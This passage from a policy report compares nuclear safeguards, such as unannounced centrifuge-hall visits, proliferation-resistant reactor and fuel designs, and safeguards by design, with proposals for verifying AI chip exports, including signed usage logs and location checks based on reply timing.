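| Inspectors install fixed monitors and plant staff replace sealed modules | Inspectors at first, then mostly staff | Inspectorates had no experience of it |
| Plant staff install and service fixed monitors | Staff | Nobody had any experience of it |
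| Inspectors carry portable instruments | Inspectors | They may see secrets |
| Plant staff carry sealed portable instruments | Staff | Inspectors outside must verify where each reading comes from |

Gordon and colleagues considered the sealed portable instruments the hardest to put into practice. Someone outside the hall would need proof that the instrument was beside the right pipe when it took the reading. Verifying a chip's location poses much the same problem.

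The project also studied approaches that kept inspectors out of the cascade hall. On 4 February 1983 it settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors into the hall a limited number of times a year, on days the operator can't predict. The project's report, published by Menzel in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, calls this the best solution for commercial centrifuge plants in NPT states.

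The United States still disagreed with West Germany and Japan about whether NPT safeguards should address undeclared material and activities. Some governments also suspected that Washington wanted to stop other states from enriching uranium. By late 1981, according to Walker, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch, their partners in Urenco, would make their own agreement with the inspectors for Almelo.

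The participants could agree because they negotiated what an inspector could do in the hall and left the purpose of the inspection open. A government that rejected a search for undeclared activities could still accept a walk through the hall to confirm the declared design. The rules were also to apply equally to every technology holder, and Britain and the United States accepted them although both were nuclear-weapon states. Technical studies played a part, but the summary of a talk by Walker at Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the outcome on cascade access largely to political compromise.

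### The terms of a visit

According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), the IAEA typically makes 4 to 14 unannounced visits a year and normally asks to be in the cascade hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Boyer gives 4 to 12 visits for plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Some states do not allow visits at night, at weekends or on holidays.

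Inside the hall, inspectors may:

- look for unreported equipment that feeds gas in or takes it out
- check whether anyone has connected cascades in series to reach a higher enrichment
- measure the gas in the header pipes, which connect many centrifuges
- wipe surfaces to collect traces of high enriched uranium
- take samples of the gas, although operators seldom allow this in practice

Other rules restrict what inspectors can learn. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* explains that the project recommended a go/no-go measurement. The instrument only has to establish that the gas is below 20% uranium-235, so inspectors don't need a precise reading. Inspectors compare the hall with reference photographs kept at the plant in an enclosure under both IAEA and state seals. Operators and states generally do not permit surveillance cameras in the hall. High-resolution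 laser scans, which helped inspectors at Rokkasho, are sensitive in enrichment plants because they can capture details of the design.

Inspectors don't need to see a centrifuge's rotor or bearings, which the casing normally hides. They do need to follow the pipes, so Durst and colleagues recommend running the pipes overhead or under removable covers and labeling them clearly. The IAEA suggests fixed inspection routes and visual barriers. It accepts curtains or covers over equipment only where restricting access to the location can't protect the secret. Operators have little time to hide anything in the two hours before inspectors enter, so designers should arrange the hall so that nothing secret is visible.

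### Why the day has to be a surprise

Suppose inspectors make 12 visits a year on independent random days, and always notice misuse if they arrive while it is visible. If the misuse is visible for 30 days, one visit has a 30 in 365 chance of falling within that period. The chance that at least one of the 12 does is:

1 − (1 − 30/365)¹² = 64%

For misuse visible for 60 days, it rises to 88%. The number of visits makes a large difference:

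| Misuse visible for | 4 visits a year | 12 visits | 14 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| 7 days | 7% | 21% | 24% |
| 30 days | 29% | 64% | 70% |
| 60 days | 51% | 88% | 92% |

A 90% chance of detecting a 30-day misuse would take 27 visits. Unannounced visits at the usual frequency are therefore a substantial deterrent to slow cheating but a poor defence against a quick dash for weapons material. Swipe samples improve the odds of detection because particles can remain on surfaces after the operator has restored the pipes.

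This protection disappears if the operator knows the dates. Twelve evenly spaced visits leave gaps of about 30 days. An operator could re-pipe a unit after one visit and restore it before the next, and an inspector looking at the pipes could not detect the change. Even if re-piping and restoring the unit took half of the gap, the example plant could make about six significant quantities in the remaining time.

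Knowing even part of the inspection schedule helps the operator. If 12 visits were a strict annual limit and the twelfth came in October, the operator would be safe from further visits until January. If visits took place only on weekdays, inspectors would never see anything that the operator could set up and remove within a weekend. Two hours' notice helps the operator less, since restoring a re-piped cascade should take much longer.

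Inspectors' visits are least effective at detecting extra production of low enriched uranium, because a cascade enriching undeclared uranium to 5% works the same way as one enriching declared uranium. Only the additional cylinders or connections would reveal the extra production, and inspectors have to be there to see them.

For declared cylinders, the IAEA can combine random checks with an electronic mailbox. The operator reports each cylinder movement to the mailbox soon after it happens and can't retract the entry. The cylinder then stays in an agreed place for a set time in case inspectors select it. The operator therefore commits to a figure before knowing whether inspectors will check it.

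### The covered centrifuges at Resende

Brazil resisted these rules in 2004, when a state company was preparing to start a plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges designed by the navy. Brazilian officials had concealed parts of the plant from visiting inspectors. *Brazil IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (Arms Control Today, 2005) recounts Brazil's argument that its centrifuges were novel and needed protection from competitors. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil was reportedly concerned that two hours would not be enough to cover the centrifuges. Brazil claimed a commercial advantage from using two magnetic bearings instead of one.

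Arms Control Today reported that Brazil offered to allow tests on the uranium entering and leaving the plant and on the surrounding area. This would have put inspectors back in the position they had been in at Almelo. The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) counted ten other centrifuge plants where the agency already carried out such inspections. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004) argued that the terms would set a precedent for what Iran and later builders of enrichment plants could demand.

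Secrecy also made Brazil look more suspicious. Squassoni and Fite describe persistent rumours that the covers hid foreign technology Brazil had obtained covertly. Some observers estimated that the plant could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil denied.

The two sides tested a compromise before settling on it. In October 2004, three inspectors visited under agreed restrictions to see whether these would impede their work, according to Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004). They reportedly saw pipes and valves but not other centrifuge components. They returned in November to check the design. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently cover the bearings in the first module, which had four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The inspection plan also added containment and surveillance where gas enters and leaves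 the cascades. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison in *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

If the covers hid only the bearings, inspectors lost little, because they cannot tell from the bearings how highly the plant enriches uranium. A suitable casing would have hidden the bearings permanently, so they would not have needed covering for inspections. But by the time the dispute became public, the first module was already being prepared for operation, so only later modules could have new casings.

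### Centrifuges the host may not open

Brazil wanted to keep its centrifuge design secret from inspectors. When a state buys centrifuges from abroad, the supplier may also want to keep the design secret from the buyer. In a "black box" sale, the supplier provides the centrifuges as sealed units that the buyer may run but not open.

France accepted centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC) on such terms for its Georges Besse II plant. The French company Orano operates the plant with ETC's technology (Boella, Dransart and colleagues, 2021). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, goes beyond protecting designs by asking suppliers to encourage buyers to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation as an alternative to purely national plants (guidelines reproduced in EDAM, 2012).

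Sealing a centrifuge makes it harder to copy, but the host can still connect the machines differently, so sealed plants also need inspection. Georges Besse II has been designated for IAEA safeguards since the project began, and its first verification approach resembled those at other enrichment plants.

Buyers can use exported AI chips without access to the full design, as they can with centrifuges sold as black boxes. Black-box sales show that states will buy important equipment they are not allowed to examine. These sales are weaker evidence that states will accept equipment that reports on them, because the seal on a centrifuge protects the supplier's secrets but does not reveal what the host does with the machine.

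### Monitors that watch between visits

Inspectors can also measure enrichment continuously. An early device, the continuous enrichment monitor, checked for highly enriched uranium in the pipes that carry the product. It had seen only limited use by 2009, and someone had to replace its radioactive source every two or three years.

The newer on-line enrichment monitor combines three measurements. Gamma rays show how much uranium-235 is in the gas, while pressure and temperature show how much gas the pipe contains in total. After a correction for uranium deposits on the pipe wall:

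enrichment is proportional to gamma signal × temperature ÷ pressure

If the gamma signal doubles while temperature and pressure stay the same, the enrichment has doubled. Goldston and colleagues propose fitting monitors to each unit's pipes for feed, product and tails (the gas left over after enrichment). Their example plant would need 24 monitors. The pipes lie outside the cascade hall, so the equipment doesn't require a view of the centrifuges. In January 2016 the IAEA announced a new enrichment monitor for verifying Iran's commitments under its nuclear agreement, but Iran later removed monitoring equipment.

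An operator could evade such a monitor by declaring a unit closed for maintenance and connecting its cascades to undeclared equipment. Gas would stop flowing past the monitor, as it would during genuine maintenance. Scales under the feed and product cylinders would also show that the declared flow had stopped, but not why, and the operator shares control of them. Inspectors could visit the hall during every maintenance period, but that would burden both sides.

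Goldston and colleagues suggest remote seals on the ports an operator would need for re-piping, and detectors for hydrogen fluoride. This gas forms when uranium hexafluoride escapes from an opened pipe and meets moist air. A suspicious combination of signals could trigger an unannounced inspection within days, instead of at the next random date. False alarms would have to be extremely rare. In return, operators might be able to ship enriched uranium without waiting for inspectors, which would also leave less of it on site that could quickly be turned into weapons material.

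Testing such equipment in a working plant can expose secrets. In August 2024, Urenco (2024) marked the development of a centre at Capenhurst in England for testing verification technology and training people to use it. The centre occupies a decommissioned enrichment plant, according to Nuclear News' *Decommissioned enrichment plant gets second life as safeguards training center* (2024).

### Surprise visits to computers

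Owners of data centres would want to protect their models, customers' data and perhaps the design of their networks. Before inspections began, they could agree with inspectors on a route, a list of instruments and the form in which each result would be reported. An instrument might show only whether a training run stayed below a limit, as the go/no-go check does for enrichment. Owners would also need certification that the instrument recorded nothing else. The terms would probably be easier to accept if the states proposing them applied them to their own data centres, as the members of the Hexapartite project did with their enrichment plants.

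Unpredictable visits would work best for detecting physical changes. An operator is unlikely to remove thousands of chips or rewire a large data centre within two hours, so inspectors who gave that much notice could still count the chips and compare the connections with those declared. But the operator could switch from a forbidden training run to a permitted one within minutes, so even an inspector who arrived without notice might see only the permitted run.

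Inspectors would therefore need records that the operator can't erase, such as signed logs kept in the chips. These logs would let inspectors detect misuse after it ended, as particles on the surfaces of a cascade hall do. Inspectors could use the logs in a system like the mailbox for uranium cylinders, in which the operator would submit a signed summary of every job before learning which jobs inspectors had chosen to examine.

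## Reactor and fuel designs meant to hinder weapons use

Almost any reactor that runs on uranium produces plutonium. The way fuel enters and leaves the reactor partly determines how easily a state could divert that plutonium and how soon inspectors would notice. Engineers have also proposed fuels, cores and reprocessing methods that would make the plutonium harder to reach or use. These proposals aim for proliferation resistance, the nuclear counterpart of limits built into chips.

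### How a reactor refuels

Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, the isotope bomb designers prefer. If the fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which they don't want. An operator who wants good weapons material therefore removes the fuel after weeks or months, whereas fuel in a light water reactor normally stays for several years.

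Removing fuel early from a light water reactor is conspicuous because the operator has to shut the reactor down and open it, and the power station stops supplying electricity. Most reactors under safeguards run for 12 to 18 months between refuellings, according to the IAEA guide for reactor designers, and inspectors usually keep the core sealed throughout. They prefer to put the seal on the slab or shield above the reactor vessel, where they can reach it. Before a refuelling, they may add a temporary camera in case a permanent one fails.

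Canada's CANDU and some other reactors refuel while running. Operators can push small bundles of fuel through the core on any day, so they can remove fuel early without a shutdown, and inspectors have no regular chance to see the core open. Inspectors rely instead on radiation detectors that register each discharge from the core and on counters along the route to the spent fuel pond. Operators often store the spent bundles in layers, which hides the lower ones from an inspector looking down into the water. If operators divide the store into several sealed enclosures, inspectors do not have to recheck all of it when one seal or camera fails.

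In a pebble-bed reactor, the fuel is in graphite balls that move through the core. Inspectors can't identify every ball, so an automatic monitor has to count them and distinguish fresh, spent and damaged fuel from plain graphite. Radiation keeps inspectors away from the vessels, so they would seal and film the access hatches instead. Checks before start-up therefore matter more, because inspectors need to know that the hatches are the only way in.

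Some molten salt reactors dissolve the fuel in a hot liquid that circulates through the core. Inspectors would have no individual fuel items to count and would have to measure the moving radioactive liquid, much as they do in a reprocessing plant. In 2014 the IAEA expected this to need considerable research because most of the instruments did not exist.

| Reactor | What inspectors count | What they seal | What they film or monitor | Spent fuel items holding 8 kg of plutonium (rough) |
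|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Assemblies in the stores, and in the core during refuelling | Core, and the channel to the pond | Reactor hall and pond | 2 |
| Refuelled while running | Bundles leaving the core | Groups of stored bundles | Core discharges and pond | 100 |
| Pebble bed | Pebbles passing a monitor | Fresh fuel drums, feed hoppers and hatches | Hatches and pebble flow | Tens of thousands |
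| Molten salt | Nothing; they measure quantities and flows | Still to be developed | Salt flow, with sensors that trigger other sensors | No items |

A thief would have to take far more fuel pebbles than fuel assemblies to get the same amount of nuclear material, but a pebble is much easier to hide. Counting is also reliable only if the items stay intact. If a plant can take assemblies apart to replace damaged rods, an assembly with the right serial number may have rods missing.

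### Plutonium that is harder to use

One proposal is to ensure that a reactor's plutonium contains a high proportion of unfavourable isotopes. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons, which can start the chain reaction while the bomb's explosives are still compressing the metal. The bomb then blows itself apart early and releases less energy. A kilogram of plutonium-240 emits about a million neutrons a second. In weapons-grade plutonium it might make up 6% of the total, and in plutonium from a light water reactor about 24%:

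8 kg × 6% = 0.48 kg, or about 0.5 million neutrons a second

8 kg × 24% = 1.92 kg, or about 1.9 million neutrons a second

The objection to relying on an unfavourable mix of plutonium isotopes is that a bomb that goes off too soon still produces a nuclear explosion. Even a simple design could release energy equal to roughly a thousand tonnes of high explosive, and a skilled designer can reduce the problem by compressing the metal faster. In 1977 the United States disclosed that it had successfully tested a device using reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. Sceptics reply that the government has never published the exact isotopic mix, and that "reactor-grade" then included purer plutonium than most power reactors produce today. But the host country also decides when to remove the fuel, and can get purer plutonium by taking it out early.

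Some designs make better weapons material even in normal operation. Fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, can have a blanket of depleted uranium around the core, and new plutonium forms in this blanket. According to the IAEA's guide, this plutonium contains very little of the isotopes heavier than plutonium-239. Inspectors can therefore measure it more accurately, but it is also more useful to a bomb designer.

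Another proposal is to add plutonium-238, which gives off about 570 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with about 2 watts for plutonium-239. Designers could mix neptunium-237 into the fresh fuel, where some of it would absorb neutrons and turn into plutonium-238. If a tenth of the plutonium were plutonium-238, a significant quantity would produce:

8 kg × 10% × 570 W/kg = 456 W

Without plutonium-238, 8 kg of plutonium-239 would produce about 15 W of heat. The extra heat from plutonium-238 could damage the explosives around the plutonium or distort the metal, but a bomb designer might conduct the heat away or insert the plutonium shortly before use. The IAEA exempts plutonium from safeguards only if it contains at least 80% plutonium-238. Below that, the significant quantity remains 8 kg. A host country that made its own fuel could also leave out the neptunium that produces plutonium-238,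 or put ordinary uranium in the reactor alongside the treated fuel. Neptunium-237 can itself sustain a nuclear explosion, so stocks of it would need monitoring too.

### Cores that stay closed for years

Several small reactors are designed to run for a decade or more without refuelling. In some plans, a factory loads the fuel and seals the reactor, and the supplier later takes the whole unit back. The host would have no refuelling machine or pond of spent fuel. According to the IAEA's guide, having fewer occasions to open the core makes it much more difficult to misuse the reactor or divert its fuel.

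Inspectors normally verify a reactor core when the operator opens it for refuelling. SCK CEN's *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores*, a project notice from the Belgian nuclear research centre, notes that existing methods assume this happens every year or two. If a seal on a long-life core failed, inspectors might have to wait years to confirm what was inside, or ask the operator to open a reactor built to stay shut. Some of these reactors use liquid metal coolant, so inspectors couldn't see the fuel even with the lid off.

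A long-life core has to start with enough spare fuel to run for years, so designers add materials that absorb the surplus neutrons and gradually burn away. Someone could put uranium in the core to absorb some of these neutrons and make plutonium. The guide warns that an outside observer might not be able to distinguish this uranium from the normal absorbers because the reactor's readings would be similar. Designers therefore have to show that nobody can insert or remove such material. Some long-life designs may also need uranium enriched above 20%, which a host could use for weapons without first irradiating it.

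A sealed core makes a seizure obvious because the host has to break the seal. But by then the host has the entire core, including several years' worth of plutonium. The outcome depends on how quickly the host can process the fuel and how quickly other governments respond.

### The dispute over pyroprocessing

Most commercial reprocessing plants use a chemical method called PUREX, which separates plutonium from everything else in the fuel. Even the Rokkasho plant, whose final powder contains uranium, separates the plutonium first and mixes uranium back in later. Advocates of other methods want plants that produce no pure plutonium at any stage.

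Pyroprocessing is the most disputed of these. The operator puts the spent fuel in molten salt and passes an electric current through it to collect the uranium. Plutonium behaves much like neptunium, americium and curium in the salt, so it is hard to collect without them. *Nuclear fuel reprocessing* (Woo, Chirayath and Fuhrmann, 2020) describes the main products as an ingot of depleted uranium and one of equal parts uranium and the plutonium mixture. The second ingot is hotter and more radioactive than pure plutonium and needs more chemical processing before it can be used in an ordinary bomb design. However, its plutonium isn't very dilute. If plutonium made up nine-tenths of the mixture, about 18 kg of the ingot would contain a significant quantity of plutonium.

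Hannum, an advocate, says pyroprocessing was meant to remove waste products and recycle everything else, not to extract plutonium. He blames an exaggerated fear of proliferation for the US Congress's decision to end the programme after a pilot demonstration in the mid-1990s. Critics object to reviving reprocessing at all. In 2006 the US government announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, which included new reprocessing methods that officials presented as safer. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *The Global Nuclear Energy Partnership* argued that the plan would only increase the threats of proliferation and terrorism, and that it abandoned the policy against commercial use of plutonium developed by the Ford and Carter administrations.

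In *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (2009), Bari, Cheng and colleagues from US national laboratories and a consultancy tested the safety claim by comparing PUREX with pyroprocessing and two liquid-based alternatives, COEX and UREX+. COEX keeps some uranium with the plutonium. UREX+ is a family of processes whose products range from plutonium with only neptunium to plutonium with uranium and several other elements.

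The comparison used a method from the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on research into new reactors. Analysts choose a threat, such as a host state that secretly diverts material or openly leaves the NPT, and trace the routes it could take to a significant quantity. They then judge each route on six measures. The last column below applies the results for mixed products to a state that already knows how to run a reprocessing plant.

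| Measure | What it estimates | Effect of a mixed product on a capable state |
|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | The skill and equipment needed to overcome the barriers | Small, because the state has the skills |
| Cost | The money and staff needed | Small compared with a state's resources |
| Time | The minimum time from start to finish | A few days to a few weeks to convert the plant |
| Material type | How useful the material is for explosives | Less useful, until the state separates the plutonium |
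| Detection probability | The chance that inspectors discover the attempt | Possibly high while inspectors remain, but no help after the state expels them |
| Detection resource efficiency | How well safeguards use staff, equipment and money | Possibly worse, because some mixtures are harder to measure |

Bari and colleagues found that alternative reprocessing methods were only modestly better than PUREX at hindering weapons use, and mainly against non-state groups. The versions of UREX+ that leave only neptunium with the plutonium offered essentially no improvement. Pyroprocessing was in the best-rated group, but the differences between the mixed products were not very significant for a state. A state that had prepared could convert a plant to make pure plutonium in an estimated few days to a few weeks. Negotiating an international response could take as long or longer.

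The finding deserves some weight because two of the laboratories involved, Argonne and Idaho, had worked on pyroprocessing for decades and had little reason to play down its advantages. But it is an expert judgement about hypothetical plants, and it assumes that the host country is under full safeguards and has accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Without the protocol, a small hidden plant for purifying the product would be harder to find.

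Mixed products can also make inspection harder. Pyroprocessing has no equivalent of Rokkasho's input accountability tank. Curium in the mixture emits so many neutrons that it can mask the signal from plutonium. Bari and colleagues concluded that some of the alternatives would need entirely new safeguards approaches and recommended keeping reprocessing to a few states with strong non-proliferation records.

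### Why a thief and a state need different barriers

The Generation IV method assesses theft and sabotage under physical protection, separately from proliferation resistance. It measures physical protection by the attacker's chance of success, the consequences of the attack, and the resources needed to prevent it. A design feature can therefore do well on physical protection and poorly on proliferation resistance.

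A group that stole a mixed ingot would need a shielded workshop, chemists and enough time to separate the plutonium before the police found them. The host state already has shielded cells, trained staff and legal control of the site. Radiation that might injure a thief is routine in a plant that handles everything by remote control. Bari and colleagues thought that even the dose from the most radioactive products was unlikely to deter an attacker who was willing to be injured.

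A state can hire more chemists to overcome a technical barrier, but that doesn't remove the risk that inspectors will detect the effort. *Improving the Safeguardability of Nuclear Facilities* (Bjornard, Bari and colleagues, 2009) counts effective IAEA safeguards as a key part of proliferation resistance, alongside the plant's own features. On this view, a plant with slightly weaker technical barriers may be the better choice if inspectors can measure its nuclear material well. The six measures don't specify how to weigh detection against delay, so governments still have to decide.

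### Safeguards by design for small reactors

Developers of new reactors can include safeguards before construction begins. Mayhew reports in *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, a 2024 conference paper, that developers in 18 countries were working on more than 80 small reactor designs in 2022. Many of the developers are private start-ups that have never dealt with the IAEA. Mayhew writes that most either don't know about safeguards requirements or are not considering them.

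Mayhew describes a circular problem. The IAEA can't oblige designers to take part, so it looks to governments and industry. Governments look to industry, and industry looks to the IAEA. Some designers approach the agency hoping for an endorsement that would help them sell reactors, which it cannot give. If the agency approached companies itself, it might appear to favour some, and governments have similar worries. It also lacks the money and staff to contact every developer.

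The legal duties apply to designers late and only indirectly. The buyer's state must give the IAEA design information once it decides to build, but the designer may be in a nuclear-weapon state that has no duty to let inspectors verify fuel there. If a factory in that state seals fuel into a core and exports it, inspectors may not see the reactor until they can no longer look inside. Mayhew finds no settled answer to who would supply the early design information in such a sale.

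Vendors have some commercial reasons to cooperate on safeguards. Westinghouse, a US reactor company, identified three ways safeguards could hurt the business case for an advanced reactor: direct costs, extra design work with possible delays, and uncertainty about cost and launch date. It weighed these against access to markets in states that require safeguards. In 2023 it concluded that the net effect was positive for its eVinci microreactor, where it had considered safeguards from the start. However, Westinghouse was assessing its own product. A start-up that expects its first customers to be in a nuclear-weapon state has less to gain. Mayhew notes that designers generally put safety first, security second and safeguards last.

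Addressing safeguards late caused problems at Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor. Builders left some seals where inspectors could hardly reach them, and strict computer security rules made it difficult to send monitoring data off site, according to a 2022 white paper by STUK and FANC, the Finnish and Belgian nuclear regulators. Finland changed its nuclear legislation in 2008, largely because of this project. Since 2011, STUK's regulations have required preliminary design information within 60 days of parliament ratifying the decision in principle to build.

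Belgium has relied on recommendations. Before design work began on new spent fuel stores at the Doel and Tihange power stations, FANC sent the operator a note on what it expected for safety, security and safeguards together. The operator replied with a file of proposed measures, which it could then pass to designers and suppliers. STUK and FANC consider the file a powerful tool, but an operator with an established regulator in its own country is an easier case than a foreign start-up. STUK and FANC also write that without a national rule or intervention, operators usually submit everything close to the deadline.

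Even Finland's rule requires only early information, not a design that is easy to inspect. In 2024 Mayhew knew of no state that made safeguards by design a condition of a licence. That may be changing, since an IAEA official said more recently, in World Nuclear News' *South Korea to submit safeguards report for SMR design*, that many countries were increasingly integrating the practice into licensing for small reactors. He did not say how many had made it compulsory.

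According to the same article, the IAEA began a joint task on small reactors in 2018, which ten member states now support. The most concrete result so far concerns South Korea's SMART100, a pressurised water reactor refuelled every three years. It was set to be the first small reactor for which a developer formally submitted a safeguards technical report, which the IAEA would use to check provisions for accounting, inspectors' access and design verification. South Korea approved the standard design in 2024 and its developers are looking for buyers abroad, but no SMART100 has been built yet.

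Work on less familiar designs is at an earlier stage. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports preparations for pyroprocessing plants and molten salt, floating, micro and pebble-bed reactors. Staff were evaluating inspection concepts and possible instruments, and looking for design changes that would make inspection easier. In *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, Madden, an IAEA evaluator, previewed a 2026 symposium with an evening for industry and a training day for engineers and project managers. It took place in Vienna that November with around 1,000 participants, according to WAM's *UAE reinforces commitment to nuclear non-proliferation at IAEA Safeguards Symposium* (2026). Such events may help with the lack of awareness that Mayhew describes, but the decision is still the designer's.

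### Limits on a host that owns the machine

There is no clear case of a design feature stopping a determined host state on its own, though such a case would be hard to recognise, since a state that gives up on a difficult route to a weapon seldom announces it. The best-known attempt to redesign a reactor to hinder weapons use was at Arak, where Iran undertook in the 2015 nuclear agreement to rebuild an unfinished heavy water reactor so that it would produce much less plutonium. The design was never the only barrier, because Iran had agreed to the change and inspectors were there to check it. Israel bombed the site in June 2025, before the reactor had operated.

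Each of these features has a more modest use if someone is watching and can act in the time gained. The operator of a light water reactor must shut it down to remove fuel early, and the host of a reactor with a sealed core must break a seal to reach the fuel. A mixed plutonium product adds days or weeks of work.

A limit built into a chip would probably work the same way. It could stop a smuggler or a small company without a laboratory for examining chips, much as a mixed ingot hinders a thief. But a state with thousands of the chips can take some apart and have its best engineers work on the rest. The delay may also be less dependable than in the nuclear case. A state has to separate every kilogram of plutonium it wants, whereas a method of disabling a chip's limit, once found, might work on every chip of the same model. Designers could reduce this risk by giving each chip its own keys,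 so that breaking one chip's limit wouldn't unlock the others.

Experience with reactors and fuel suggests that limits are more useful when bypassing them requires an act that others can see. If a chip had to renew its authorisation every few months, a host that disabled the limit would also stop requesting renewals, and the exporter would notice. The missing requests would be a reason to inspect, although the chip might instead have broken or been retired.

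Chips should be less prone to Mayhew's circular problem, because a handful of companies design most AI accelerators and an exporting state can require a feature as a condition of sale. But as with the factory-sealed core, an international inspectorate that first saw a chip in the buyer's data centre would have to trust the exporter about what was inside. To check for itself, the inspectorate would need access to the design and to samples from the production line before the chips were shipped, and the exporting state would have to allow that on its territory.

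## Checking where a chip is

US officials have few ways of finding out whether an exported chip has stayed with its buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, relies on trade and licensing records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign customers. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told Tavenner in October 2026 that BIS uncovers smuggling with these methods but is struggling with AI chips (*Should We Track AI Chips?*). Factories outside the United States make most of the chips sold abroad, and a chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Such figures are very uncertain because researchers extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and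 journalists have uncovered.

The authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden device tracks only one shipment, and only until someone finds it. Location verification would instead check the location of the chip itself repeatedly after the buyer has installed it.

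*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), favours locating a chip by timing its replies to a message. This is much less precise than GPS, with a range of about 10 to 1,000 km, but it is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light. GPS is accurate to between about 3 and 100 m, but the paper notes that anyone can fake a GPS signal for about $200, and that satellite signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Phone masts and wifi routers can place a device to within 50 to 500 m in a city, but a chip would typically need an antenna, and the method relies on insecure public networks.

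### Timing a signed reply

The check needs a server at a known place, called a landmark, and a chip that holds a secret key. It has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from that chip's key.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

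The number has to be random. If an operator could predict it, the chip could sign it in advance and an accomplice near the server could send the signature at the right moment.

The signal travels out and back, so it can have covered at most half the total path in each direction:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Here d is the distance from the server to the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre and 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. For a reply that takes 10 ms:

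in fibre: 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

in a vacuum: 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The fibre figure suits ordinary internet traffic. The vacuum figure is safer because radio signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, but it gives a circle with more than twice the area.

Replies take longer than the distance alone requires because cables make detours, routers hold traffic in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. At fibre speed, two milliseconds of signing add 200 km to the estimated distance. If a regulator subtracted a standard signing time, an operator who found a way to sign faster would make the chip look nearer than it is.

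Every one of these delays makes the chip look farther away. An operator can add more delay by holding the reply back, but can't make the reply arrive before light could have carried it. Relaying the messages through a computer in the approved country works well against checks that rely on internet addresses, but it doesn't help here because the random number still has to travel to the chip and the signature still has to travel back.

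This protection holds only if the regulator calculates with a physical speed limit. Some methods use typical internet delays instead, which gives a smaller circle. IAPS warns that an adversary could defeat these methods with dark fibre, a private cable without other traffic, because replies would arrive sooner than they would with typical internet delays.

### Ruling out a country

For export controls, it may be enough to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. IAPS treats this as a separate and easier problem than finding a chip anywhere in the world, and thinks that chipmakers should probably add the function as soon as possible. A single server can do it if the chip replies before a chip in the forbidden country could have. For China, rough distances give these limits:

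| Server | Nearest large Chinese territory | Reply must take less than (fibre) | Reply must take less than (vacuum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, about 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Tokyo | North-eastern border, about 1,100 km | 11 ms | 7 ms |
| Hanoi | Southern border, about 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, so a chip there could answer the Singapore server in 3 ms over a direct fibre. Even if detours and signing tripled that time, the reply would still rule out China. To rule out China as well, a chip in Hanoi would have to receive the number, sign it and return it within 1.4 ms. An honest operator there might never pass, in which case someone would have to visit.

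The precision of the check also depends on the network. In a 2024 exercise in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, pings from British Columbia took several times longer to reach Microsoft's cloud servers than Amazon's. The slower route would give a regulator a less precise estimate of the chip's location, even if the servers were equally far away.

Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. Suppose two servers are 1,200 km apart, and a chip answers one in 8 ms and the other in 6 ms. At fibre speed, those times put the chip within 800 km of the first and 600 km of the second. The circles overlap in a lens about 200 km wide and 710 km long, and a third server off to one side could shrink that area.

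APNIC's *Securing Internet geolocation* (2018) describes a system of this kind that researchers built for web browsers. It tests the location a user claims. Three servers surrounding that location measure their delays to the browser and compare them with the delays between the servers, which shows whether the device is inside the triangle they form. They repeat the measurements to allow for irregularities in the network. The system also times each direction separately and uses the smaller delay, which helps when traffic takes a slower route one way than the other.

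If the software treats each server's measured delay as an estimate of distance, an operator could shift the chip's apparent position in a chosen direction by delaying replies to some servers and not others. If the software treats each delay as setting a maximum distance, extra delay only enlarges the circles in which the chip could be. The true position stays inside all of them, so the regulator gets a less precise location but not a false one.

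### What a timely reply leaves open

A reply shows roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The round-trip time would be the same in both cases. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checks on a chip's location from checks on who uses it and checks on what it is used for.

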